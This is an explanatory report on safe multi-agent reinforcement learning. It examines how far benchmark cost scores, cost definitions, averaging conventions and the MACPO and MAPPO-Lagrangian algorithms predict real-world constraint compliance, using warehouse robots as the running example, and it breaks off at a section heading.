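# How Well Safety Benchmarks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Predict Constraint Compliance in Deployment

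## Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning and what its benchmarks are taken to show

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning (safe MARL) trains several agents by trial and error to earn reward while keeping to stated constraints. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a car or a drone. After an agent acts, it receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to make high-scoring actions more likely. Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe multi-agent reinforcement learning as finding optimal decision policies for two or more agents in a shared environment.

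Researchers compare safe MARL algorithms on benchmarks, which are simulated tasks with a fixed scoring method. Alongside the reward, a benchmark reports a cost, a number that grows when the agents do something its designers counted as unsafe. Readers often take a lower cost as evidence that an algorithm would also behave more safely in the real world. That may be so, but the inference depends on many assumptions about how simulated cost relates to real-world safety.

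### A warehouse with twenty robots

A warehouse might use twenty mobile robots to carry goods from storage to packing stations, and the robots must share the aisles without colliding. That is a realistic fleet size, since *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) simulated six real warehouses with fleets of 8 to 65 robots. A whole company can have far more, and *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) drew on movement data from hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. In the pathfinding paper, the operator's goal is to maximize throughput while avoiding collisions and staying within limits on computing time. The paper searches for ordinary program code instead of training neural networks, but a safe multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) problem has the same structure, in that one quantity is maximized while others are kept within limits.

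Each robot in the example is an agent. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The network might take in the robot's position, its load and the positions of nearby robots, and output a speed and a direction. The reward might be one point for each delivery. An episode is one limited period of operation, such as a simulated hour, after which the simulator resets.

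A training run is the whole learning process, from an untrained network to a finished policy, and it usually takes many episodes. Its seed is the number that fixes its randomness, including the network's initial weights and the robots' exploratory actions. Running the same algorithm with another seed produces a different set of policies, and the robots may collide more often under them. A benchmark score normally summarises several runs of an algorithm, but the warehouse installs the policies from only one run.

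### The constrained Markov game

The standard formal model of safe MARL is the constrained Markov game. In a Markov game several agents act at once in a shared environment, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and on what all of them do. The word "constrained" adds costs and limits. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, set out a version for cooperating agents that share one reward. With a single cost for each agent, the objective is:

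maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜⁱ) ] ≤ cᵢ, for every agent i

The symbols read as follows in the warehouse.

- π is the joint policy, meaning the rules of all twenty robots taken together.
- t counts time steps from zero, and Σₜ adds up over them.
- sₜ is the state at step t: where every robot is, how fast it moves and what it carries.
- aₜ is the joint action, a list of what all twenty robots do at that step, and aₜⁱ is robot i's own entry in the list.
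- R is the reward for that state and joint action.
- Cᵢ is robot i's cost function. It might give 1 whenever the robot is in contact with another robot and 0 otherwise.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later events count for less. With γ at 0.99, a contact a hundred steps ahead weighs about 37 percent as much as one now.
- E is the expected value, the average over everything random: starting positions, noise in the robots' motion, the policies' own random choices.
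- J(π) is therefore the expected total reward, Jᵢ(π) is robot i's expected total cost, and cᵢ is its cost limit, the largest expected total allowed.

Gu and colleagues let each agent have several costs, each with its own limit, so a robot could have one limit for contacts and another for speeding near people.

The constraint applies to an average. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per episode, ignoring discounting, and each contact between robots has a cost of 1. A robot meets the limit if it touches another robot once in every ten episodes. It also meets the limit if it has 99 clean episodes and one pile-up with a cost of 10. The violation rate, which is the share of episodes with at least one violation, is 10 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second, but an operator may well fear the pile-up more. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues,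 2026) lists other ways to write the requirement: a limit at every time step, a cap on the probability of failure, or a limit on the average of the worst outcomes. It treats the expected total cost as the usual form, partly because the theory behind that form is well developed. The expected total can also express a probability. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state that cannot be left, and 0 otherwise, the expected total is essentially the discounted chance of failure.

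Many algorithms handle the constraint by penalising cost. In the simplest case, with one shared cost, they maximise J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − c), where J_C(π) is the team's expected total cost, c is its limit and λ is the penalty weight. The algorithm raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it once the cost falls below. It aims for zero cost only if the designer sets the limit at zero. Gu and colleagues also propose a stricter method, MACPO, which restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. They prove that an idealised version keeps every successive joint policy within its limits and never reduces reward. The neural-network version relies on approximations and can exceed a limit, in which case a recovery step brings the cost back down. Both the proof and the recovery step cover only the costs written into the game, so they don't cover anything that matters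 in the warehouse but is missing from those costs.

### Why several agents make safety harder

Each agent can behave safely on its own while the agents' joint action is unsafe. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. The warehouse has the same problem wherever two aisles meet. Two robots collide if both go but not if one waits, so an engineer could not tell whether either robot's decision was safe without knowing what the other did. Twenty robots make 190 pairs, and three or more can block one another in ways that no pair would. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that designers can split some safety requirements into a separate part for each agent, but that collision avoidance inherently depends on the agents' joint configuration.

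It is also hard to work out which agent should change its behaviour. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) describe three warehouse robots carrying one large payload towards an obstacle. To avoid it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep heading for the goal. If the learning algorithm penalises all three equally for a crash, the corrections conflict and the team can deadlock.

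Zheng and colleagues use one cost and one budget for the whole team and divide responsibility for the cost among the agents during training. In the formulation of Gu and colleagues, each agent has its own cost, which depends on the state and its own action, and other agents affect that cost through later states. They note that a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that instant, but the disrupted traffic can cause hazards soon afterwards. Both formulations are constrained Markov games, but the same numerical limit can allow different amounts of contact. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per episode and every contact costs 1. A shared budget allows an average of one contact in ten episodes across the fleet. Separate limits for twenty robots allow a combined expected cost of 2 per episode, which is an average of one contact per episode because each contact between two robots counts towards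 both robots' costs.

Another difficulty is that the agents learn at the same time. Each robot's environment includes the other nineteen, so it shifts whenever they adapt, as the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. If one robot learns to give way at a crossing, a second may learn to drive through without slowing because the way is always clear. If the first then finds that giving way loses it deliveries and stops doing so, the second robot's habit becomes dangerous even though its own behaviour hasn't changed. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis et al., 2019) warns that agents can enter an endless cycle of adapting to one another.

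Freezing the policies after training stops the cycle, but each robot's safety still depends on the other robots. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the environment stay fixed, because the other agents have updated their policies. Expected cost can change in the same way, since Jᵢ(π) depends on the whole joint policy. A claim that robot 7 keeps to its limit is therefore a claim about robot 7 operating alongside nineteen particular robots. If the operator replaces half the fleet with another supplier's machines, the old cost figure no longer applies.

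### From a lower score to a safe warehouse

A benchmark gain is a lower cost, or a higher reward at an allowed cost, than earlier methods achieved on the same benchmark. Constraint compliance means meeting the safety requirement that matters in the deployed system, whether or not the benchmark's cost captures it. For example, an operator may require that no robot ever strikes a person, while the simulator contains no people and counts contacts between robots. The word "safe" also has several technical meanings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five definitions, including never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe and always being able to return to any state already visited. A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost without meeting either of these definitions.

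It is easy to read a benchmark result as a claim about compliance in deployment. The 2021 paper that introduced MACPO opens with the example of a robot that should not damage its parts while delivering an item to a warehouse shelf. Gu and colleagues then test their algorithms on simulated robots, conclude that these "can consistently satisfy safety constraints", and leave physical tests to future work. Formally, the conclusion means that a simulated cost stays within a limit, but a warehouse manager could easily read it as a prediction about real robots in the warehouse.

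Whether the prediction would hold depends on external validity, the degree to which a result found under test conditions applies outside them. The idea comes from the social sciences. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) quote Campbell and Stanley (1963), who asked to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises. In safe MARL, the effect is the difference a new training method makes to cost, and the new settings include other floor plans, other fleets and real machines.

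Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score supports conclusions beyond the benchmark only when combined with further assumptions. To examine such a conclusion, they recommend breaking the inference into steps, stating the conditions for each step, collecting evidence for and against those conditions, and limiting the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For safe MARL, the inference has five steps.

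1. *The score measures the right thing.* The events that add to the cost are the events the operator wants to prevent, and they add to it in proportion to how much they matter. A cost that treats a brushed bumper and a toppled shelf alike fails here.
2. *The gain reproduces.* Another team that repeats the comparison, with its own code and with equal care in tuning the older method, finds the same advantage.
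3. *The sample is large enough.* The researchers ran enough training runs and enough test episodes to separate a real difference from luck. A fleet that collides in one hour out of a thousand will get through a twenty-hour test without a collision about 98 times in 100.
4. *The gain carries over to other tasks and teammates.* It survives a new floor plan, a fleet of forty, or robots whose policies came from a different training run.
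5. *The gain carries over to the physical system.* Wheels slip, sensors lag and radio messages arrive late. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on physical hardware. What runs on the hardware may also include a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and changes it if it would break a constraint.

The links correspond fairly closely to four kinds of validity that *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) takes from the social sciences and applies to research on large general-purpose models. Measuring the right thing is a matter of construct validity. Reproduction bears on internal validity, which is whether the new algorithm caused the gain rather than something else, such as better tuning. Sample size affects statistical validity, and both kinds of generalization concern external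 validity.

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps in such an inference to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the inference may fail even if the others hold. Strengthening one step does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a thousand training runs give a very precise estimate of a cost, but if the cost function ignores people, the estimate does not show whether the robots hit them.

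### Predicting a ranking and predicting a rate

How closely benchmark results must match behavior in deployment depends on what someone wants to predict. A researcher choosing between two algorithms needs to know which is safer. An operator deciding whether people may walk among the robots needs to know how often the robots will violate the safety requirement. A benchmark could predict either one without predicting the other.

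A benchmark can rank methods correctly and still be far off on their violation rates. If method A has a collision in 1 of every 1,000 hours in simulation and method B in 1 of every 100, but on the real floor the figures are 1 in 20 for A and 1 in 5 for B, the ranking is correct, yet A's real violation rate is fifty times its simulated one. The ranking can also be wrong when the rates are nearly right. If A and B have collisions in 10 and 11 of every 1,000 simulated hours, and in 12 and 11 of every 1,000 real hours, both simulated rates are within 20 percent of the real ones, but the benchmark ranks A as safer when B is.

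A benchmark can still rank methods correctly when its simulator's errors affect them all alike. For example, if the simulator leaves out wheel slip, and slip multiplies every method's collisions by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, but predicting the collision rate requires knowing that factor. Slip may also hurt one method much more than another, for instance one that earns its reward by taking corners tightly, and then the ranking can be wrong too.

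Freiesleben and Zezulka draw the same distinction for image classification, where they find that benchmarks support conclusions about how models rank better than conclusions about their absolute error rates. Whether this holds for safe MARL requires separate evidence, because one robot's mistake changes what the other robots encounter next, whereas mislabeling a photograph doesn't change the photograph.

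## What the test environments contain and what their cost scores mean

A cost score is relevant to a real warehouse only if the simulated events it measures resemble the events an operator wants to prevent. In several of the best-known safe MARL tasks, there is little resemblance because the agents are limbs of one simulated robot and the unsafe event is running too fast. Other tasks resemble a warehouse more closely, with separate robots in a shared space or cars on a road, but even in these tasks, very different behaviour can produce the same average cost.

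### Agents that share a body

Gu and colleagues built the first two safe MARL suites in 2021 to test their own algorithms. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Its robots include the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, and each agent controls some of a robot's joints. In the 4x2-Ant task, four agents control two joints each. They must learn to move the robot together, and the cost rises when it hits an obstacle or enters another unsafe area. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite divides robot arms among agents in the same way. In its peg-in-hole task, the agents must insert the peg while keeping the arms out of unsafe areas. Gu and colleagues justify splitting a robot among agents by pointing to modular robots, which people can quickly assemble from parts for different jobs. In 2023 Gu and several of the same co-authors added Safe Multi-Agent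 Isaac Gym, based on a simulator that runs many copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also divides each robot's body among several agents, but it replaces the obstacles with a speed limit. In its multi-agent velocity tasks, the robot earns more reward by running faster, and the cost rises by 1 at every time step on which its speed exceeds a threshold, however far above it the speed is. An episode has 1,000 steps, so the usual cost limit of 25 allows speeding on an average of 2.5 percent of steps. MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm that ignores cost, reached a cost of 894 with an Ant divided between two agents, so the robot was speeding on roughly nine steps in ten.

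The speed thresholds have little to do with harm. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, list a limit of 2.522 for an Ant divided between two agents and 2.418 for one divided among four, although the number of policies moving a machine's legs should not affect its safe speed. According to the suite's online documentation, Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent*, the developers found the thresholds by experiment for eight typical ways of dividing the bodies, so the thresholds are not necessarily speeds at which anything gets hurt.

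These tasks keep some of the difficulty of teamwork, because each agent senses and moves only its own joints and the body's speed depends on what all the agents do together. But the front and back halves of an Ant are always joined, so they cannot collide, block each other in an aisle or meet at a crossing. None of the eight standard divisions has more than six agents. A warehouse may also have speed limits, but they would probably be stricter near people and junctions. The simulated robot runs on empty ground, so its limit is the same everywhere. A low cost in a velocity task is therefore evidence that several learners can jointly limit one body's speed. That is a real achievement, but it does not show that twenty robots can safely share a floor.

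### Suites with separate machines

Safety-Gymnasium also has tasks in which whole robots share a space. In the MultiGoal family, as Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, describe it, the agents travel to their goals through shared terrain, and unsafe positions or contacts add to the cost. Each agent sees only part of its surroundings, so the agents have to work out who gives way without being told. Of all the suite's multi-agent tasks, these look most like the warehouse, and they are also harder. Patel and Truong compared five algorithms and report that none reached the cost budget within the training period in any MultiGoal setting, whereas three of the five finished the velocity tasks well within it on average. (The same paper also lists returns from MultiGoal policies that met the budget, so the statement may apply only to the end of training.)

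In Ji and colleagues' hand tasks, one simulated robot hand throws a ball, and another catches it and puts it at a target. The constraint applies to a single forefinger. In the simpler version, one of its joints can turn 20 degrees either way, and each step on which it turns more than 10 degrees adds 1 to the cost. The stricter version restricts three joints, but still adds only 1 per step however many of them are out of range. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation justifies these limits on the grounds that a policy can appear to transfer well from simulation and yet break a physical hand by driving it too hard. That is a plausible reason for limiting joint angles, but it does not explain the choice of 10 degrees. The documentation also describes FreightFranka, a task inspired by automated warehouses that has only two agents, a mobile base and a robot arm. They have different bodies and different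 jobs, as machines in a warehouse often do.

All of these suites need someone to write the cost as a formula. Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, argue that this becomes impractical when rules are numerous, depend on context or change often. Their benchmark, LaMaSafe, gives the agents rules in ordinary English instead. It has three environments:

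- In Grid, two agents look for coloured balls while avoiding whichever of lava, water and grass the current rule forbids. Entering a forbidden square adds 1 to the cost, and so does coming within one square of another agent.
- In Goal, simulated robots move to changing targets. Depending on the rule, they must avoid hazard zones or fragile vases, and coming within a metre of each other counts as a collision.
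- In Highway, five learning cars share a road with five others under rules taken from the UK Highway Code. A collision adds 5 to the cost and a breach of a rule adds 1.

Because of the weights its designers chose, a total cost of 10 in Highway could mean two crashes or ten rule breaches without a crash, which few road users would consider equally safe. LaMaSafe also adds a new source of measurement error. The learning agents never receive the true violation count. Instead, a set of language models predicts a cost from the rule and a text description of each agent's situation, and the agents learn to lower that prediction. The benchmark correctly scores the agents on the true count, so an error in the predicted cost shows up as violations in the score.

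Wang and colleagues note that LaMaSafe mostly covers local rules and rules between pairs of agents, such as keeping a distance. It largely lacks limits that apply to a whole group, such as limits on congestion or shared resources. Zheng and colleagues test two constraints of that kind. In their navigation task, four agents must stay close enough to remain in radio contact throughout the episode. In their traffic task, six districts send vehicles through a shared centre, which must never hold more than about 8,786 vehicles at once. Similar congestion occurs in a warehouse when too many robots converge on the same packing stations.

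None of these tasks includes a person walking between the robots. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully covered constraints concerning people who work with machines, and that the transfer of their results to complex, safety-critical real-world uses "may be limited". They name trials on physical robots as future work. Papers that use the suite can sound more confident. Patel and Truong write of "deployment" safety and of cost compliance at deployment, which would usually mean that the system had been installed somewhere, but their figures come from evaluation episodes in the simulator where the policies were trained.

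### What an average cost of 20 can hide

Suppose a benchmark sets a cost limit of 25 and each unit of cost is one time step in contact with another robot. A tester runs two policies for ten episodes each. Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth. Both average 20, so both pass, and a results table would show them as equally safe.

The average cost can't show whether A or B is safer in practice, because that depends on the real requirement. If any contact is unacceptable, perhaps because the robots carry glass, A fails in every episode and B fails in one out of ten. If brief contact is harmless and only long contact does damage, for example by overheating a motor that keeps pushing, A never fails and B still fails in one out of ten.

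Papers define "violation rate" differently, and the choice of definition can reverse the ranking of policies A and B. Patel and Truong define it as the share of evaluation episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget, which gives 0 percent for A and 10 percent for B. If it is instead the share of episodes with at least one violation, A scores 100 percent and B still scores 10 percent.

The mean cost across training runs can also meet the limit when some of the runs do not. One variant of Shmueli and Shperberg's method, tested on a simulated HalfCheetah divided between two agents, had a mean cost of 19.1 against a limit of 25, but only two of its three runs ended within the limit. An operator who deployed the policies from the third run would have a team that exceeds the limit on average.

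An operator can write a safety requirement in at least three ways. Let C be the total cost of an episode, and let c be a function that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every safe one.

- Limit on expected total cost: E[C] ≤ d, where d is the cost limit.
- Limit on the probability of a violation: Pr(C > 0) ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable share of episodes with any violation.
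- No violation at any step: c(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every time t, where xₜ is the state at that time.

A limit on the average cost also limits the probability of high-cost episodes, by Markov's inequality. If costs are never negative, the share of episodes with a cost of at least k is at most the average cost divided by k. With an average of 20, at most 10 percent of episodes can reach a cost of 200, and policy B reaches that maximum. But for episodes with a cost of at least 1, the bound is 2,000 percent, which rules out nothing. To guarantee through the average alone that no more than 1 percent of episodes contain a one-step contact, the designer would need a limit of 0.01, which is 2,500 times stricter than 25. At a limit of zero, the three requirements are equivalent, except for events with probability zero.

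The cost a paper reports can also differ from the cost it constrains. Patel and Truong, for example, define their constraint with discounting but report the plain sum over the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1 percent as much as one at the start. A policy could therefore satisfy the discounted constraint comfortably and still collide often late in the episode. Shmueli and Shperberg avoid this problem in their constraint by limiting the undiscounted total.

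Some recent methods adopt the strictest definition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, require the team to stay out of unsafe states at all future times, and build on a 2025 method for safe multi-agent control by Zhang and colleagues. This requirement is hard to learn directly. The best achievable result changes abruptly between states from which the team can stay safe and states from which it cannot, and neural networks approximate such jumps badly. The epigraph form removes the jump by adding a variable z, which acts as a budget for the task's own running cost, such as time or energy:

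V(x, z) = min over actions of max{ worst future value of c, total task cost − z }

For a given state x and budget z, the method looks for actions that minimize the larger of the two terms. If V is zero or less, both terms are zero or less, so the team never enters an unsafe state and stays within its task budget. The smallest z for which this holds is the lowest task cost the team can achieve safely. The tests used simulated particles and divided MuJoCo robots. The method's definition of safety is strict, but the learned policy can still fail because the networks only approximate V. The method also assumes that the current state and actions fully determine what happens next. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, ruling out every contact may be impossible, and a limit on the probability of contact may be the strictest achievable requirement.

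The average is still useful for two reasons. First, an expected total is a sum of one term for each time step, so the networks that predict future reward need only small changes to predict future cost. The probability of at least one violation is harder to split this way, because a second violation in the same episode adds nothing, so the algorithm has to track whether one has already happened. Second, averages suit harms that accumulate, such as wear, energy use or emissions. If the cost in the example measured tyre wear, policies A and B would each cause 200 units of wear over ten shifts, and the maintenance bill would be about the same. Averages are misleading for harms that do not accumulate, which usually include collisions.

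### From one robot to the whole fleet

Many benchmarks also average the cost over the agents. Under the convention that Patel and Truong follow, the software averages the agents' costs at each step, then sums those averages over the episode. If two robots touch for one step and each incurs a cost of 1, the score rises by 1 in a team of two but by only 0.1 in a fleet of twenty, where the other eighteen robots incur no cost. With a limit of 25, the fleet could have 250 such contacts in one episode and still pass. Comparing scores between team sizes is therefore misleading unless the reader first multiplies each score by the number of agents.

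The violation rate for individual agents can be much lower than the rate for the whole fleet. If each of twenty robots completes 99 percent of its episodes without a violation, and their violations are independent, the chance that the whole fleet has a clean episode is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. The operator would then see at least one violation in nearly one in five episodes.

Independence is a strong assumption for robots that share aisles, but we can bound the fleet's violation rate without it. The probability that at least one of the 20 robots has a violation is at least 1 percent, the probability for any single robot, and at most 20 percent, the sum of the individual probabilities. Between 80 and 99 percent of episodes are therefore free of violations. The figure is 80 percent if no two robots ever have a violation in the same episode, and 99 percent if they all have them together,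 for instance in pile-ups involving the whole fleet.

Collisions between robots fall between these extremes. If every bad episode consists of one contact between one pair, each such episode counts as a violation for two robots, and the fleet has a clean episode 90 percent of the time. Each robot's violation rate is the same in all these cases, so a benchmark that reports only individual rates leaves the fleet's violation rate uncertain by a factor of twenty. Benchmarks could easily report the share of episodes in which no robot had a violation, since the simulator already has the data.

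By the same bound, an operator would need each of the twenty robots to have a violation rate of at most 0.05 percent to guarantee that 99 percent of episodes are free of violations across the whole fleet, without assuming anything about how violations coincide. For a fleet of 200, the limit would be 0.005 percent.

### Low cost from doing little

The easiest way for a robot to avoid collisions is to stay still. In the velocity tasks, a robot that has not learned to run cannot break the speed limit, so its cost of zero does not show that it has learned to act safely.

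Shmueli and Shperberg found that two older methods had much lower costs than their own method, CA-MAMBA, but also much lower rewards. CA-MAMBA trains the agents partly on episodes generated by a learned model of the environment. After a million steps with two agents each controlling part of a simulated Ant, it had a mean cost of 17.4 and a reward of 1,836. MACPO had a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 268. MAPPO-Lagrangian, which penalises cost with an adjustable weight, had a cost of 0.1 and a reward of 439. They write that the near-zero cost of the two older methods "reflects an undeveloped gait".

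This explanation favors the paper's own method, which had the higher cost, but longer runs support it for MACPO. After ten million steps with the Ant divided among four agents, MACPO's reward had risen from 374 to 1,287 and its cost from 0.3 to 23.6, just under the limit. Violations increased as the robot learned to run. The explanation fits MAPPO-Lagrangian less well. It too had barely learned to move after a million steps, but in the longer run on the same task its reward rose from 562 to 1,866 while its cost fell from 0.3 to 0.1, which shows that a low cost can go with a fast gait.

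The same effect can improve published summary figures. Patel and Truong report a "feasible return", the best reward among all checkpoints (saved versions of a policy) whose average cost was within the budget. On the velocity tasks, MAPPO has a mean feasible return of 866, even though it ignores cost and finished training with an average cost of 525. This is probably because some early checkpoints were still too slow to break the speed limit. The metric counts those checkpoints even though nobody would deploy them.

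Designers can write the cost function so that agents can't keep their cost low by avoiding the task. Shmueli and Shperberg also used battles from the video game StarCraft, in which each agent controls one soldier and each soldier lost adds 1 to the cost. A team could keep that cost at zero by refusing to fight, so they also count the survivors as lost if enemies remain at the end (with an exception when a soldier dies on the last step). In a battle of eight against eight, when the algorithm gave cost and reward equal weight, the agents won 97 percent of the time with a cost of 1.75. With five times as much weight on cost, the agents avoided combat, never won, and received the full cost of 8.

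A second StarCraft cost, which counted pairs of moving soldiers that came too close to each other, had no such safeguard. On three of the ten maps, MACPO had a cost of zero and won no battles. On one of those maps, MACPO ranks as safer than CA-MAMBA by cost alone, although CA-MAMBA won 97 percent of its battles with a cost of 0.02.

The designer of a cost can also accidentally make agents too cautious. In LaMaSafe, Wang and colleagues removed a main component of their system, the part that checks whether a situation actually breaks the rule, leaving only a measure of the rule's relevance. With two simulated Ants, the mean cost fell from 5.8 to 4.8, which would look like an improvement on its own, but the reward fell from 11.6 to 5.1. The agents had learned to avoid situations that merely resembled violations.

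Zheng and colleagues guard against this by measuring the safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the team reaches the goal without ever breaking the constraint. In their transport task, three simulated robots push a shared package around obstacles. The table gives their results with one obstacle, as percentages of episodes. SafeDiSTL is their own method.

| Algorithm | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
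|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian had more than three times as many clean episodes as MAPPO, but the package never arrived in about four-fifths of them. Its safe success rate was slightly lower than that of MAPPO, which made no attempt to avoid the obstacle. SafeDiSTL did much better on both measures, yet more than half of its clean episodes also ended without a delivery. MACPO never reached the goal and still broke the constraint in about nine out of ten episodes.

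Safe success can't be measured on a task that has no clear finishing point. The traffic task runs continuously, so Zheng and colleagues report completed trips alongside the share of episodes in which the centre never overfilled. MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and SafeDiSTL all reduced overfilling to about the same level, but SafeDiSTL completed 71 percent as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 48 percent for MACPO and 43 percent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. A warehouse also runs continuously, so its operator would want to see deliveries per hour alongside the share of hours without a collision.

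### How bad a violation is and how long it lasts

Safe success counts an episode as a failure if it contains any violation, whether a scrape or a crash. Zheng and colleagues capture severity in the cost that SafeDiSTL uses for training. At each step, this cost rises only if the current violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode. If a package overlaps an obstacle by 2 centimetres, then 5, then 3, the algorithm adds 2, then 3, then nothing. The total is 5, the depth of the worst overlap. An ordinary cost that adds up the overlap at every step would give 10.

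The worst overlap is a sensible measure when the greatest force decides whether something breaks, but it ignores duration. One step at 5 centimetres gets the same cost score as 500 steps. The number of steps in contact would be more informative for a motor that overheats. For the same reason, the traffic results include the total time the centre spent over its limit. None of these measures covers every way contact can do harm.

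A "peak cost" in a results table may describe training rather than the final policies. Patel and Truong use the term for the highest average cost at any checkpoint during training. Their method had a peak of 231 on the velocity tasks but a final average of 12.3, because it allowed violations early in training and reduced them later. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proposes further measures of training for single agents, including how often violations occur and how quickly the algorithm gets back within the limit. These measures matter if robots learn on the real floor, where every violation can damage something. If the fleet trains entirely in simulation and the operator then freezes its policies, violations during training harm nobody, and the operator needs to know how often the final policies fail, how badly and for how long.

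## Whether a reported gain survives a change of code and settings

A cost score describes the policies that one program produced with one set of settings. If another team writes its own version of the program, or changes a setting that the original paper didn't mention, the same algorithm may produce robots that collide more or less often. Before trusting a claim that a method stays within its cost limit, an operator would want to know whether anyone else got the same result. In safe MARL, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are sensible algorithms to check first. Gu and colleagues introduced both, and later papers commonly use them as baselines, the established methods that a new one tries to beat.

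### How MACPO limits each update

MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) improves the team's policies in many small rounds. In the idealised version, a round goes as follows.

1. The algorithm works out the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward it leads to than the current policy earns on average from the same situation. It works out a cost advantage in the same way.
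2. It puts the agents in a random order.
3. The agent at the head of the order changes its policy to raise the team's expected reward, on the assumption that the others keep their old policies. The next agent then changes its own policy, taking the change just made into account, and so on down the order.
4. Each agent may choose only policies that are close to its old one and whose predicted cost stays within its limit. Researchers call this neighbourhood of allowed policies a trust region.

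Updating policies one at a time can prevent collisions at a warehouse crossing. Suppose robots 3 and 7 both give way there and lose time. If they update simultaneously, each might learn to drive on because the other gives way, and they would collide. If robot 3 updates first and learns to drive on, robot 7's update takes that change into account, and robot 7 does better by continuing to give way.

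To control cost, Gu and colleagues prove a bound on what a round of updates can do to agent i:

Jᵢ(π̄) ≤ Jᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π̄ⁱ) + νᵢ Σₕ D(πʰ, π̄ʰ)

Here π is the current joint policy and π̄ the new one. Lᵢ is the predicted change in agent i's cost from its own new policy, calculated over the states that the current team visits. D is the difference between an agent's old and new action probabilities in the state where they differ most. The sum runs over every agent h, so it includes changes by the other nineteen robots. The factor νᵢ equals 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest cost advantage.

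If the algorithm accepts only updates for which the right-hand side is at most cᵢ, the true cost cannot exceed cᵢ. The theorem that the idealised version keeps every joint policy within its limits relies on this. The argument requires a safe starting policy. If the current policy is unsafe, even leaving it unchanged violates the condition, and there may be no acceptable policy nearby.

The bound is also extremely conservative. With γ at 0.99, 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600. Suppose a robot has an expected cost of 0.08 against a limit of 0.1, and its largest cost advantage is 1. Even if its own predicted cost does not change, the bound limits the sum of the whole fleet's divergences to about 0.0000005. Training with steps that small would take far too long, and nobody could check the divergence in every possible state. The practical algorithm therefore departs from the theory in several ways.

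- It limits the average divergence over sampled states, not the largest divergence anywhere. A policy can then change a lot in a situation the robots rarely meet, such as a near-collision, without moving the average much.
- It drops the term with νᵢ. An update passes if the current cost plus the predicted change is within the limit.
- It treats reward and cost as straight lines near the current policy, and the divergence as a quadratic curve.
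- It estimates all these quantities from a finite batch of simulated experience.

The version of MACPO in Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium project sets the target for the average divergence at 0.01 per update, about 20,000 times the total in the example above. When the approximations let a policy exceed its limit, the recovery step for problems with one constraint lowers cost and ignores reward. Gu and colleagues expect recovery to be quick because each update is small, but the theorem does not cover this step.

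### How MAPPO-Lagrangian prices cost

MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the hard limit on each update with an adjustable penalty weight on cost, the λ introduced earlier. The agents still update in sequence, but each action's score is now its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. If an action gains 3 units of reward and adds 1 unit of cost, it scores 1 when λ is 2, and the agent learns to take it. When λ is 4, the same action scores −1 and the agent learns to avoid it.

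The PPO clip keeps the updates small. It comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent algorithm that does not account for safety constraints. With a clip of 0.2, the algorithm gets no further credit for raising the probability of a good action, or lowering that of a bad one, by more than 20 percent of its value before the update. This is much simpler to program than MACPO's trust region, which requires information about how each pair of a network's parameters interacts. However, the penalty weight on constraint violations can lag behind. Gu and colleagues took five gradient steps per update and note that, early in training, this can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly.

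### The original results and a second set of tasks

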